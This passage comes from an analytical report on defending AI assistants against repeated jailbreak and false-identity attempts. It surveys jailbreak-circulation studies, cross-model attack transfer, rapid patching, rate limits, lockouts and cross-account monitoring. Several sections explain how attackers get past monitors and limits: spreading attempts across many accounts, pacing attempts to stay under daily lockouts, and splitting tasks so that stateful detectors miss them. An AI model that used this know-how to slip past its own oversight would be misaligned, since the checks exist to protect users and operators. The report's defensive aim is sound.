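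Most of the 803 accounts that posted jailbreaks did so once. Only 28 kept posting them for more than 100 days, and the busiest posted 36 over 250 days. Amateurs therefore made most of the discoveries, while a few persistent people refined what worked.

Shen and colleagues sorted the jailbreaks into 131 clusters of similar texts, which they called "communities". About nine in ten clusters had fewer than nine texts. On average, each of these small clusters was shared by two accounts and circulated for 42 days. The 11 larger clusters averaged 24 accounts and 208 days. These durations measure how long people kept posting the texts, so they don't show how long each text worked.

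Shen and colleagues tested texts from the 11 large clusters on three versions of GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT. They also asked the same forbidden questions without any jailbreak.

| Version of GPT-3.5 | No jailbreak | Average jailbreak | Most successful jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% |
| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% |

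The rates without a jailbreak are high because the questions included requests for legal and financial advice, which the model often gave anyway. The average jailbreak raised the rate by 27 points in March but lowered it by 31 by November, when someone who copied a public jailbreak at random would have succeeded more often by asking directly.

The November model also refused harmless questions, such as a simple sum, when they were placed inside an old jailbreak, apparently because OpenAI had trained it to recognise the jailbreak's text. Small automatic changes to the wording raised the average success rate back to between 27% and 39%, depending on the method, which was still below the rate for asking without a jailbreak. But the most successful reworded jailbreak reached 86%, more than twice the rate for asking without one. The patch stopped people who copied jailbreaks at random, but was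 much less effective against someone who tested several reworded versions and kept the best.

*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) later checked a version of this collection by hand. Only about 900 of the 2,674 distinct entries were reusable jailbreaks. Many of the others were role-play stories written for a single purpose. Counts of "jailbreaks in circulation" can therefore be several times higher than the number of texts that many people can use for different requests.

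Piet and colleagues combined the reusable texts with others from a website where people voted on jailbreaks, and added 19,650 harmless messages. They trained a detector on the first month of data and left it unchanged. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months. Retraining it every week on its own labels, without new human ones, kept the miss rate at about 0.3%, with one harmless message in a thousand wrongly flagged.

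Self-training worked because the jailbreaks changed slowly. The data may exaggerate how slowly they change, since about 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks came from only 76 texts, reused with different harmful requests. Piet and colleagues also assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector. An operator could reasonably copy the weekly schedule, but should not expect the same miss rate.

More recent conversations suggest that ordinary users have not become much more inventive. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) found that the complexity of users' attempts stayed constant over time, while assistants' answers became less toxic. Toxicity is only a rough sign of a successful jailbreak, because a dangerous answer can contain no toxic language.

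### Pretexts that work on other models

The number of possible users, K, also depends on whether a pretext works on other companies' assistants. The best available evidence comes from two large competitions that tested whether attacks on one company's AI agents also work on another's, though both mainly involved prompt injection rather than false identity claims.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a month in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attacks on 22 models, of which over 62,000 succeeded. When the organisers tried successful attacks on other models, those that had worked on strong models usually worked on weaker ones too. Models from the same company tended to share weaknesses. If a business builds its assistant on a popular model, a pretext that someone discovers on a competitor's site may therefore work on that assistant too.

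Dziemian, Lin and colleagues measured the asymmetry more precisely in the second competition, reported in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026). They collected about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and reran 2,679 of the successful ones on every model. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Claude Opus 4.5.

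The sample of 44 attacks is small, and participants could adapt what had worked on one model for use on another, which may inflate the transfer rates. Newer models have since overtaken all of those tested. But both competitions found the same pattern, which affects what attackers pay. A pretext that beats a strong assistant costs more to find, but more people can use it. An attacker who searches on a weak assistant pays less and usually finds a pretext that works only on weak assistants. Operators of weak assistants are exposed to both kinds of pretext.

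In the second competition, a single participant wrote all 63 versions in the largest group of near-identical attacks. Between them, these attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

An attack often failed when Dziemian and colleagues tried it again, even on the model it had originally beaten. Someone using a shared pretext may therefore need two or three attempts, which raises r slightly. At 20 cents an attempt, a pretext that works half the time costs 40 cents per success.

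### Patching from a few examples

When a pretext spreads widely, the developer can easily find it too, by joining the attackers' Telegram channels or checking its own logs. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how much a developer can do with very few examples.

Peng and colleagues took six kinds of jailbreak and gave the defender one successful example of each. A language model then wrote about 1,000 variations per kind, applying the same trick to other harmful requests. The team used these variations, mixed with harmless messages, to train a classifier that screens incoming requests.

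The classifier cut the success rate of new attacks of the same six kinds by a factor of more than 240. For altered versions of each kind, which the researchers had kept out of the training data, the factor was more than 15. Refusals of ordinary messages rose only slightly. Most of the improvement came from the variations. Without them, the average success rate across both tests was 12%, and with them it was about 1.3%.

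Suppose an altered pretext succeeded 60% of the time before the patch. A fifteenfold cut would leave it at 4%, so a success would take 25 attempts on average and cost $5 instead of 33 cents. That increase is a useful defence against someone working alone. But the 4% could reflect a few wordings that work reliably and many that never do. A patch protects for longer if it leaves no reliable wording, because whoever finds one can share it, and $5 split among 1,000 users is half a cent each.

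Developers can also patch the model itself. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) describes a small trained add-on for Gemma-9B, an open model, that reduced the success rate of three known jailbreak methods from 100% to 0%. A written safety instruction left all three at 100%. The add-on was tested on one small model against known attacks, so the results don't show how well it would work against someone trying to get around it.

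The exact wording is the easiest part of a pretext to patch. Timm and colleagues rewrote most of the public jailbreaks they collected because they expected companies to have blocked the widely circulated versions. They argue that the underlying mechanism carries over to new wording. OpenAI's experience with GPT-5.6 fits this. The security vendor Penligent, summarising the model's system card, says that the UK's AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing before launch. OpenAI fixed the ones it was told about, and the institute expected further testing to find similar methods.

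Piet and colleagues tried to detect the mechanism directly. When a message gets a harmful answer, their monitor extracts the suspected jailbreak and combines it with ten other harmful requests. If the results cover at least five different kinds of harm, the monitor flags the text as a jailbreak. The monitor caught some new types of attack that the weekly detector missed, but performed worse overall, missing 4.1% of successful jailbreaks at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

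The monitor relies on a jailbreak working on many requests, which is also what makes it worth sharing. It would miss a narrower pretext. For example, a false claim to be a nurse might unlock only dosing tables, so the model would refuse all ten requests if the monitor combined the claim with topics such as bombs and fraud, and the monitor would not raise an alarm. An operator could adapt the idea by testing a suspicious claim on other restricted requests related to the same profession.

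False identity claims are also harder to patch because honest users make the same claims. A classifier can block a page of instructions telling the assistant to become a character without rules and refuse hardly any honest users, but real nurses do write "I'm a nurse". A classifier trained on a thousand variations of the false nurse story may learn to refuse real nurses too. A test on general conversations, like the one Peng and colleagues used, could easily miss this because few of the users in it would be nurses asking about doses.

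Fixes can also damage answers to similar prompts. *PatchBench* (2026) collects jailbreaks that verifiably worked on particular models, so that researchers can repair each failure and then check similar prompts for unintended changes. It is meant for people with access to the model's internals. A business that only rents a model can do something similar by saving every pretext that has worked, along with a few honest requests that resemble it, and rerunning the whole set after each change.

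### How long a fix takes

Companies can act quickly once they know about a problem, but discovering it can take far longer. Meta disabled its tool on the day it found the misuse, but the Instagram method had worked for at least 44 days by then. OpenAI says it took one business day to patch ChatGPT Agent against an attack that CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, had reported. In 2023, the jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues tested worked almost as well on the June version of GPT-3.5 as on the March one, although many had been public for months.

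Suppose 50 people a day start using a pretext that cost $278 to find. If it lasts 44 days, 2,200 people use it and each one's share of the discovery cost is 13 cents. If the developer fixes it within a day, only 50 people use it and the share is $5.56. Even the higher cost would deter few attackers, so the main benefit of the faster fix is that 2,150 fewer people get help by using the pretext.

Fast patching also hinders attackers with long projects more than those who need a single answer. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), a worked example of how a developer might argue that its protections are adequate, assumes a patch every 24 hours. Someone with a long project might get only a few answers from a jailbreak before it stops working, because they spend most of their time on other parts of the project. The man with the nurse story needs one answer and would have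 it before the first patch.

Ordinary tests measure the effects of sharing and patching badly, because a tester who finds a universal jailbreak can ask the model every prepared question in one afternoon. The safety case proposes a separate test in which the developer makes many edited versions of a known jailbreak and gives each tester a different one. An operator can then count how many versions still work after the patch and how many answers the testers obtained before it.

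Peng and colleagues accept that rapid response is a poor main defence where a single answer can cause serious harm. In those cases, the operator has to stop the first success, so the speed of the patch matters little. Rapid response suits cases in which each failure does little damage and an attacker needs many of them.

### Whether to publish, sell, hoard or report

Someone who wants to keep using a pretext has reason to keep it private, because every extra user would bring the fix closer. For this reason, some of the Discord users in Shen and colleagues' study asked others not to post their jailbreaks publicly. One cluster of texts took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit. A monitoring team that reads only public forums will learn about such texts months late.

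Selling the text of a pretext is awkward because a buyer wants to see that it works before paying, and can resell it afterwards. Selling what the pretext obtains avoids both problems and can keep the method secret, which may be why the Telegram channels advertised stolen Instagram names. A sudden supply of stolen accounts or records for sale may be an operator's first sign of an unpublished pretext.

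Publishing a pretext brings attention but gives up most of its future value. The hackers who released the Instagram video wanted to spread a political message, and they also boasted of the names they had taken. Publication does the most harm in the hours before the fix, when many people have the method and the developer may have only just learned of it.

Someone who reports a pretext to the developer can no longer keep it secret and gives up the attention they could get by sharing it publicly. A bug bounty, a reward for reporting a flaw privately, is meant to make up for this. Peng and colleagues suggest that bounties could help developers find jailbreaks in time, and cite Anthropic's programme as an example, but they didn't measure the effect.

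A bounty can't realistically be large enough to win over a criminal who expects to make half a million dollars from stolen names, but it can still work by paying other people to look for pretexts. If nine honest searchers and one criminal look equally hard and use the same methods, then nine times in ten, one of the honest searchers will find a given pretext before the criminal does. The advantage shrinks if the criminal uses different methods or knows the target better. It disappears if the developer takes a month to act on the report, because the criminal then has a month to find the same pretext.

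The competitions show that such searching can be cheap. The first offered $171,800 in prizes and got over 62,000 successful attacks, or about $2.80 per attack. The second offered $40,000 and got 8,648, or about $4.60 per attack. These figures are not a market price for a new pretext, because many of the attacks were near copies of one another and some participants probably came more for the contest than the money. But they suggest that a modest prize fund can produce far more than the one example of each kind that Peng and colleagues needed.

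If a developer pays for every text that works, a finder can collect repeatedly by rewording one idea. Paying a large sum for a new mechanism, and little or nothing for a rewording of one already reported, encourages finders to look for the problems whose patches will last longest. The developer should still accept rewordings, since they show where the last patch was too narrow.

Researchers must also decide what to share, because publishing their data helps both defenders and attackers. Dziemian and colleagues gave each participating company the attacks on its own models and gave the complete set to the British and American government institutes. They published only 95 successful attacks, all against Qwen, none of which had worked on any closed commercial model. An operator who wants to warn others about a pretext can similarly check first whether it still works on anyone else's assistant.

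## Choosing rate limits and lockouts

Websites have long limited how often someone can guess a password. Some use a rate limit, which caps the requests that one account or address can send in a given period. Others use a lockout, which suspends an account after a set number of failures. Operators of AI assistants can use both, but the same settings protect an assistant much less well than they protect a password.

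### Why limits work for passwords

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), which set the current rule for US federal systems, require a system to disable a password or code generator after at most 100 consecutive failed attempts on an account. The owner then has to set it up again. NIST chose 100 by weighing the chance of a correct guess against the number of people who would need to recover their accounts. A six-digit code has a million possible values, so 100 guesses succeed in only 0.01% of cases. But if an assistant accepts a false claim 1% of the time, 100 attempts succeed in 63% of cases.

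Some passwords that people choose are much easier to guess than a random code. In *Pushing on String*, Florêncio, Herley and van Oorschot (2016) distinguish online guessing, where the attacker submits every guess to the real server, from offline guessing, where the attacker has stolen the file of scrambled passwords and tests guesses on other computers. They estimate that a password is safe from online guessing if it can survive about a million guesses, but must survive about 100 trillion to be safe offline. Throttling, which means slowing or capping the guesses, lowers the number a password must survive online, so weaker passwords become safe from online guessing without their owners doing anything.

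Florêncio and colleagues found "compelling returns" from throttling and from blocklists, which stop people choosing the most common passwords. The two work well together because the blocklist removes the passwords an attacker would guess first, and throttling keeps the attacker from reaching the rest. For an assistant, the equivalent of a common password is a request or wording with a high success rate. The operator has to fix those separately, because an attacker can succeed with them before reaching a limit of even ten attempts.

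An attacker can also do something like offline guessing by developing a pretext on a competitor's assistant or a downloaded model, without using any attempts on the real target. No practical limit would stop someone who starts with a pretext that already works.

### What does not carry over

Someone who guesses passwords usually wants to get into a particular account. NIST's guidelines limit failed attempts on that account, so using more computers doesn't give the guesser more attempts. The man who pretends to be a nurse, however, wants a dosing table that the assistant could give to any user. He asks from his own account, and if the operator locks it, he can open another.

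Some assistants do have a target that the operator can lock. A bank's assistant, for example, can count failed ownership claims for each customer account, no matter who makes them. NIST warns that attackers can use such a limit on password attempts to lock out the real owner, and the same could happen here. The bank should therefore block access only through the chat and leave the customer another way to reach the account. Counting failures would not have stopped the Instagram takeovers, because a bug let the false claims succeed.

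A login system also clearly rejects a wrong password, whereas an assistant may refuse outright, leave out the doses, or confidently give wrong ones. To count failed attempts, the operator needs a classifier to tell these cases apart, and the classifier will sometimes be wrong.

The largest difference is that a plausible story is far more likely to work than a random guess. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, measured success on 100 harmful requests within fixed numbers of attempts. None of the ready-made templates they tested was chosen as a test of identity claims. The most successful template worked within 36 attempts on 60% of the requests to Claude Sonnet 4 and on 97% to 100% of those to five other models. A limit of 50 attempts a day would not have prevented any of these successes, though all six models are now old.

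### How long a limit makes an attacker wait

If an operator allows L attempts a day and each succeeds with probability p, an attacker needs an average of 1/(L × p) days to succeed. The table uses a limit of 50 attempts a day.

| Success rate per attempt | Average attempts needed | Wait with one account | Wait with 100 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 5 hours | 3 minutes |
| 1% | 100 | 2 days | 29 minutes |
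| 0.1% | 1,000 | 20 days | 5 hours |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 200 days | 2 days |
| 0.001% | 100,000 | 2,000 days | 20 days |

These waits assume that the attacker spaces the attempts evenly through the day. If the operator lets people use the whole day's allowance at once, the limit makes almost no difference at a p of 10%, because ten attempts at half a minute each take only five minutes. At a p of 0.1%, the limit still stretches a little over eight hours of typing into 20 days.

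Limits therefore help much more when p is already low and do little when it is high. Cutting p from 10% to 1% adds less than two days to the attacker's wait, while the same tenfold cut from 0.01% to 0.001% adds 1,800 days, or about five years. An operator whose assistant often accepts false claims should work on that first and tune the limit later.

During a 20-day delay, the developer may notice the attempts and block the pretext, or the answer may lose its value to the attacker. If neither happens, a daily limit only postpones the attacker's success. NIST's limit of 100, by contrast, caps the total number of attempts, so an attacker cannot get around it by waiting until the next day.

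To keep an attacker's chance of success on one request below 5%, an operator can allow about 0.05/p attempts in total, where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. That is 5 attempts if p is 1%, 50 if it is 0.1% and 5,000 if it is 0.001%. If p is 10%, even one attempt exceeds the 5% limit.

A limit on each account also does not limit the total number of attempts across accounts. If 1,000 people each make 50 attempts a day, and each attempt has a 0.001% chance of success, one of them will succeed every two days on average and can then share the wording with the others.

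This arithmetic assumes one fixed success rate. When requests differ in difficulty, tightening a limit may achieve less than the formula suggests, as Luo and Han's figures for plain requests show. With 5 attempts per request, GPT-4o gave harmful help on 7% of the requests and Claude Sonnet 4 on 5%. With 80 attempts, the figures were 11% and 9%. Cutting the limit from 80 attempts to 5 would have prevented only about four successes per hundred requests, because most of the requests that succeeded did so within the first 5 attempts.

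Before choosing a limit, an operator can measure how often attacks succeed within the number of attempts it would allow. *Fair ASR* (2026) compares 11 kinds of jailbreak this way, giving each the same number of calls to the target model. For an operator, the right number is the daily limit multiplied by the number of days and the number of accounts a determined attacker could plausibly use.

### What a lockout costs each side

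Suppose an operator suspends any account after five refusals, and a false claim succeeds 1% of the time. Each account gives the attacker a 4.9% chance of success before it is suspended, so a success takes about 20 accounts on average. At $30 each, as in the earlier examples, they cost about $600. The man with the nurse story values his answer at $500, so he should give up. If the claim succeeded 10% of the time, he would need only two or three accounts, costing about $73, and would carry on.

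At $1 each, the 20 accounts would cost only $20. The price depends largely on what the operator asks for at sign-up. An email address costs almost nothing, while a phone number or payment card is harder to replace. Suspension also matters less to someone with a large budget or a strong motive, and it did not stop GAO's investigators.

Honest users also accumulate refusals. Someone whose messages are refused 5% of the time has a 56% chance of reaching five refusals within 100 messages, and a 97% chance within 200. If the count never resets, the operator will eventually suspend nearly every regular user with that refusal rate.

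Professionals who ask sensitive questions are even more likely to be locked out. If the assistant answers dosing questions from self-described nurses only 10% of the time, a real nurse who asks five such questions in one shift has a 59% chance of losing her account.

Counting only recent refusals makes honest users less likely to be suspended. If the operator suspends an account after five refusals in one day, the chance that an honest user who sends 20 messages a day is suspended over 100 messages falls from 56% to about 1.3%, assuming refusals are independent. In practice, refusals will tend to cluster because people ask several questions about the same subject.

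But the daily reset also helps a patient attacker, who can stop at four refusals a day and never be locked out. For him, the lockout is only a rate limit of about four attempts a day per account. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, he succeeds after about 25 days on average with one account, or little more than a day with 20.

NIST's password rule avoids much of this problem because a correct password is good evidence that the owner is back, so the system can safely reset the count of failed attempts. Harmless questions to an assistant don't provide such evidence. An attacker can ask them as easily as anyone else, so a lockout has almost no effect if the operator resets the count after every ordinary answer.

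### Slowing people down instead of suspending them

Suspension is one of several responses to repeated failures. CSF Tools' *03.01.08*, which reproduces a security requirement for failed logins, also lists delaying the next attempt, alerting an administrator, and locking the account for a fixed time. Automatic lockouts are usually temporary because an attacker could otherwise use them to keep the real user out. OWASP's *2.2.1 Anti-automation controls are effective at attacks*, part of a standard for web applications, adds restrictions based on location or device and puzzles that are hard for scripts to solve.

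A delay can start small and grow quickly. If the first refusal makes the user wait one second and each further refusal doubles the wait, an honest user who is refused five times waits 31 seconds in total. Ten refusals add up to 17 minutes, and twenty to 12 days. The operator could halve the current wait after each day without a refusal, so that occasional refusals don't build up over months. Someone with many accounts can wait on all of them at the same time, but a delay at least makes a mistake about an honest user easy to correct.

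NIST combines delay and lockout for fingerprint and face recognition, which sometimes reject the right person. In the basic version of its rule, the system waits at least 30 seconds before each attempt after the fifth failure, and stops accepting that method after 50 failures. This rule is a better model for an assistant than the password rule, because an assistant also turns away many people who are telling the truth.

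### What to count, and for whom

Counting every request is simple and needs no classifier, but it most restricts the honest users who send the most messages. A programmer might send 50 messages in a morning without asking for anything sensitive. Counting only refusals wouldn't affect that programmer, but it penalises nurses whose requests are refused and misses every attempt that succeeded.

An operator can partly avoid both problems by counting every request for restricted material, whether the assistant answers or refuses. A general assistant might allow hundreds of messages a day but only five requests for hospital dosing tables. The operator still needs a classifier to recognise the subject, but that is easier than deciding whether the user is lying. Nurses who need more than five tables a day could get a higher allowance by signing in through their hospital.

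The operator also has to decide whose requests to add together:

- **One account.** This is the fairest unit, since nobody suffers for what a stranger did. It is also the easiest to replace.
- **One payment method.** A card or bank account is harder to replace than an email address. But a family may share a card, a company may pay for 500 employees with one, and free users have none.
- **One internet address.** This catches a careless script that uses many accounts. It also adds together everyone on a hospital's network, where many of the honest dosing questions come from.

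It is sensible to suspend an account only on evidence about that account, and to use identifiers that accounts share, such as a payment card, for milder measures. If the assistant refuses the same request from several accounts on one card, the operator can slow them all down or have a person review them, without cutting off a whole company because of one employee.

### Comparing attempts with one another

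Cross-attempt monitoring means looking for patterns across many requests or accounts instead of judging each request alone. The idea comes from securing image classifiers, which are programs that label pictures. Tiny changes to a picture can make a classifier mislabel it, but an attacker who sees only the labels may have to submit thousands of nearly identical versions to find a change that works.

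In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) built a detector that looks for a series of similar pictures from one account. It stores a compressed description of each picture a user submits and compares every new picture with the 50 most similar earlier ones from the same account. If the new picture is too close to those 50 on average, the operator bans the account. Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of ordinary pictures.

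One study measured how many accounts an attacker would lose to bans. Two existing attacks always succeeded eventually, but triggered an average of 288 and 6,377 detections. The best attack adapted to the detector still triggered about 97, so an attacker would need about 97 accounts to alter one picture. If the operator stored queries for 100 hours, an attacker would need more than a year to succeed undetected with a single account.

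Chen and colleagues also point out that if the operator bans an account immediately, the attacker can tell which query triggered the ban. They propose delaying the ban until one of a fixed series of later queries. With one such schedule, the attacker gets at most 10% more queries and still needs about 88 accounts.

A detector that checks each account separately is weak against someone with many accounts, as *Blacklight* (2020) pointed out. Blacklight therefore compares each query with recent queries from all users, and rejects close matches instead of banning users. In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) adapted existing attacks to four defences of this general kind and raised the attacks' success rates from almost 0% to almost 100%. Operators should therefore be sceptical of any monitor that its developers tested only on attackers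 unaware of it.

Image attacks also give a monitor far more queries to analyse than most false identity claims do. A detector that needs 50 earlier queries for comparison cannot flag anything until it has them. By then, a liar with a per-attempt success rate of 1% has a 40% chance of having succeeded, and one with a rate of 10% has almost certainly succeeded. Monitoring, like a rate limit, only helps here if the attacker fails many times first.

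Innocent people send similar queries too. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) gives the example of stills from a security camera, which are nearly identical because the scene hardly changes. A class of nursing students with the same homework would likewise send an assistant similar questions.

### Monitoring language models

The simplest monitors for language models add up suspicion within one conversation. *Peak + Accumulation* (2026) describes a score that combines the most suspicious message, the share of messages that look suspicious, and the variety of warning signs. An average would not work because it can never exceed the score of the most suspicious message, however long the person persists. The combined score caught 90.8% of 588 attacks and wrongly flagged 1.20% of 10,066 ordinary conversations.

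At those rates, most of the monitor's flags would be wrong when attacks are rare. In a million conversations that include 100 attacks, it would catch about 91 attacks and flag 12,000 innocent conversations. Fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct, so an operator should not automatically suspend people who are flagged. The score also resets with each new conversation, so the monitor is a poor defence against retries.

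*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries*, a 2025 study of monitoring across conversations, tested a monitor that reads many separate inputs together. Attackers who split a harmful task into innocent-looking parts could still often get past it. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, took this further with a monitor that works on live traffic from many accounts:

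1. An ordinary monitor gives each request a score for how suspicious it looks.
2. The software turns the request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and places it in a group with similar requests from other users.
3. When a group has collected enough suspicious requests, or a single request looks suspicious enough, a language model reads the related requests together.
4. The language model decides whether to allow the new request or refuse it.

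About 99% of traffic never reaches the slow third step, so most users notice no delay. The system makes the comparison before it sends the answer, just as doctors had to check prescription databases before prescribing.

Brown and colleagues tested the monitor on cyberattacks split among several accounts and hidden in ordinary traffic. When harmless conversations outnumbered harmful ones ten to one, it caught 81% to 87% of the attacks and interrupted 2.4% to 3.1% of harmless conversations. At a hundred to one, it caught 66% and interrupted 1.5%, while an ordinary monitor with the same rate of false alarms caught 55%. At that rate, a service with a million harmless conversations a day would interrupt about 15,000 of them, and harmful conversations would probably be much rarer than one in a hundred.

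The most important result for retries came from a two-month exercise in which six testers made more than 100,000 attacks under 1,159 user IDs. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because the testers reused variants of the same attack even after switching IDs. It flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions. A longer history within one conversation helped at first, but the benefit soon levelled off.

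The testers also found that early versions sometimes divided one attack among neighbouring groups, and kept ambiguous examples so long that false alarms rose. Brown and colleagues changed the design to compare each request with several related groups and discard duplicates. They accept that an attacker who works hard at disguise can still hide some of the evidence.

Much larger attacks should be easier to notice. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) reports an automated attack that needed about 660,000 queries and drew many flags. Monitoring whole batches of queries might catch such an attack.

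None of these tests measured false claims to be a nurse or a police officer. If a man claims to be a nurse, then a doctor, then a pharmacist, while asking for the same dosing table, a monitor that groups requests by meaning could link his attempts. But it would also group him with real nurses who want the same table. Claims to three incompatible professions under one payment card would be much better evidence than the similarity of the requests.

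### What providers do, and what gets in the way

Providers already use most of these measures in some form. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026), a paper about training models on the answers of another company's model, lists usage quotas, rate limits, behavioural fingerprinting (recognising users by how they use the service) and monitoring for coordinated activity. It also repeats OpenAI's allegation that the Chinese developer DeepSeek sent queries through third parties to avoid detection. When an intermediary mixes many customers' requests, the provider can learn little about any one customer from a per-account limit.

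OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes bans on clusters of linked accounts. In one case, the company banned a group of ChatGPT accounts and an API customer that together ran a romance scam, probably from Cambodia. In another, it banned a small set of accounts whose users wrote in simplified Chinese, worked mostly during business hours in mainland China and hid their location. Such clues can link accounts that don't share a name or payment card. But these cases involved organised groups, so they give little indication of how soon one person who repeats a false claim would lose an account.

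Paid plans weaken rate limits because higher limits are part of what customers pay for. According to Chen and colleagues, Google's image-labelling service allowed each user 1,800 queries a minute in 2019. At that speed, an attacker with a p of 0.001% would wait less than an hour for a success instead of 2,000 days. Since few customers need thousands of dosing tables, an operator can still sell a high general limit and set a separate, low limit for restricted subjects.

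A company that builds an app on a provider's model may send the messages of thousands of people through one account. If the provider suspends that account to stop one person making false identity claims, everyone loses the service. The company is better placed to act because it knows which user sent each message. It can set its own limits and give the provider a code that identifies each user without revealing their name.

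Privacy limits how long operators can keep the records these systems rely on. Suppose an operator deletes its records after 30 days and suspends accounts at five refusals. Someone with 25 accounts can make four attempts on each, 100 in all, and start again a month later without losing an account. Keeping records for longer would make this harder, but the operator would also be storing honest users' questions about their illnesses, debts and legal troubles for longer.

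Operators can reduce that risk by storing less. A lockout needs only the date and general subject of each refusal, so operators can delete the text. A monitor that groups requests by meaning needs either the text or a numerical version of it, as in Chen and colleagues' compressed pictures. The numerical version takes less space but still describes what someone asked, so the operator should protect it and delete it on the same schedule as the text.

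## Choosing how random an assistant's answers should be

Rate limits and lockouts make each retry slower or more expensive. An operator can also remove chance from the assistant's decision, so that resending the same text always gets the same result. But then a pretext that works once will work every time, for everyone who copies it.

### Two systems with the same success rate

Suppose two assistants, A and B, each accept a false claim to be a nurse 5% of the time. A always accepts the same 5% of wordings and refuses the rest, while B has a 5% chance of accepting each attempt, whatever the wording. An evaluator who tries a thousand wordings once each will measure a success rate of about 5% for both.

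| What the attacker does | Chance of success against A | Chance of success against B |
|---|---|---|
| Sends one wording once | 5% | 5% |
| Sends one wording 50 times | 5% | 92% |
| Sends 50 different wordings once each | 92% | 92% |
| Sends a wording that has already worked once | 100% | 5% |

Resending a refused wording to system A does not help, but each resend to system B is a new attempt with a 5% chance of success. The probability that 50 such attempts all fail is 0.95^50, or about 8%. Someone who changes the wording each time gets 50 separate chances against either system.

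Randomness therefore helps a lone attacker who resends one text but hurts attackers who share successful wordings. Against either system, finding a success takes 20 attempts on average, which costs $4 at 20 cents each. Once someone finds a wording that works against A, they can share it, and each later user pays only 20 cents. Sharing a wording doesn't help against B, so every user pays $4 on average. For 1,000 users, the total is about $204 against A and $4,000 against B.

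A monitor also has far more failed attempts to detect on system B, where the 1,000 users fail about 19,000 times in total. On system A, only the person who finds the working wording fails, about 19 times, and the other 999 people succeed on their first try. But A's developer can block the shared wording after noticing it, whereas B's developer has no particular wording to block and has to lower the success rate for all wordings.

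A real nurse may prefer B. If her phrasing is among the 95% that A refuses, resending it will never get an answer, and she has no way of knowing that different words would work. On B, she may get an answer by sending the same message again, just as the liar may.

Real assistants fall somewhere between the two. If a tenth of wordings each worked half the time and the rest never worked, the single-attempt rate would again be 5%. Someone who sent a randomly chosen wording fifty times would then have a 10% chance of succeeding at least once, and a wording that had worked once would work again half the time.

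An evaluator can find out where an assistant falls between systems A and B by resending every wording that succeeded and counting how often those wordings work again. A rate close to 100% points to system A, and a rate close to the single-attempt rate points to system B. People should check the original successes first, because any refusals that a grader mistook for help will fail when resent and make the assistant look more random than it is.

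### How often refusals change

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request 20 times, once for each combination of four temperatures and five random seeds (the numbers that start the software's sequence of random draws). Another model labelled each answer as a refusal, partial help or compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests received different labels under different settings.

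The table gives the share of requests whose label changed when only the seed changed.

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% |

Labels changed even at temperature zero, where the seed should make no difference. Computers that process many requests together can round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next, which sometimes changes a word. Llama gave identical text for all five seeds on 73% of requests, but Qwen 2.5 did so on only 18%. The labelling model also sometimes gave different labels to identical answers, which accounted for at least 9 of Qwen 2.5's 81 label changes at temperature zero.

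Many changes were between refusal and partial help. Across the four models, an average of 24.9% of requests changed label over the 20 settings, but only 11.4% did when Larsen counted partial help as refusal. Changes were concentrated in certain subjects. In one breakdown, 89% of requests for copyrighted text were unstable, meaning fewer than 16 of the 20 answers had the same label, compared with 22% of hacking requests and none of the 15 self-harm requests. Requests whose proper answer depends on who is asking, such as requests for hospital dosing tables, may well be closer to the copyright figure than to the self-harm one.

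More randomness did not consistently raise average compliance. In Larsen's data, full compliance was lowest at temperature 1, at 3.0%, perhaps because some answers at that setting were too muddled to help. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, sent identical prompts 100 times each and found a small effect in the other direction, with unsafe answers rising from 5.5% at temperature zero to 7.6% at temperature 1. An operator who checks only the average could change the temperature, see almost no difference, and miss a large change in the chance that resending a prompt eventually works.

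Larsen also estimated how many attempts it would take to get a compliant answer by resending a request. Among the 454 combinations of model and request with at least one compliant answer, the median expected number of attempts was 2. A model that needs two attempts on average complies about half the time, so many of these requests would often succeed without resending. With only 20 answers per request, the study would also miss nearly all requests that succeed once in a thousand attempts, for which automated resending would help most.

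Larsen recommends at least three samples per request, because the most common label among three usually matches the most common label among all 20. This rule is sensible for measuring typical behaviour but wrong for measuring retries. If a model refuses 19 times and complies once, the most common label is "refuse", but the attacker has the answer. An evaluator measuring retries should therefore record whether any attempt succeeded.

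### What temperature zero prevents

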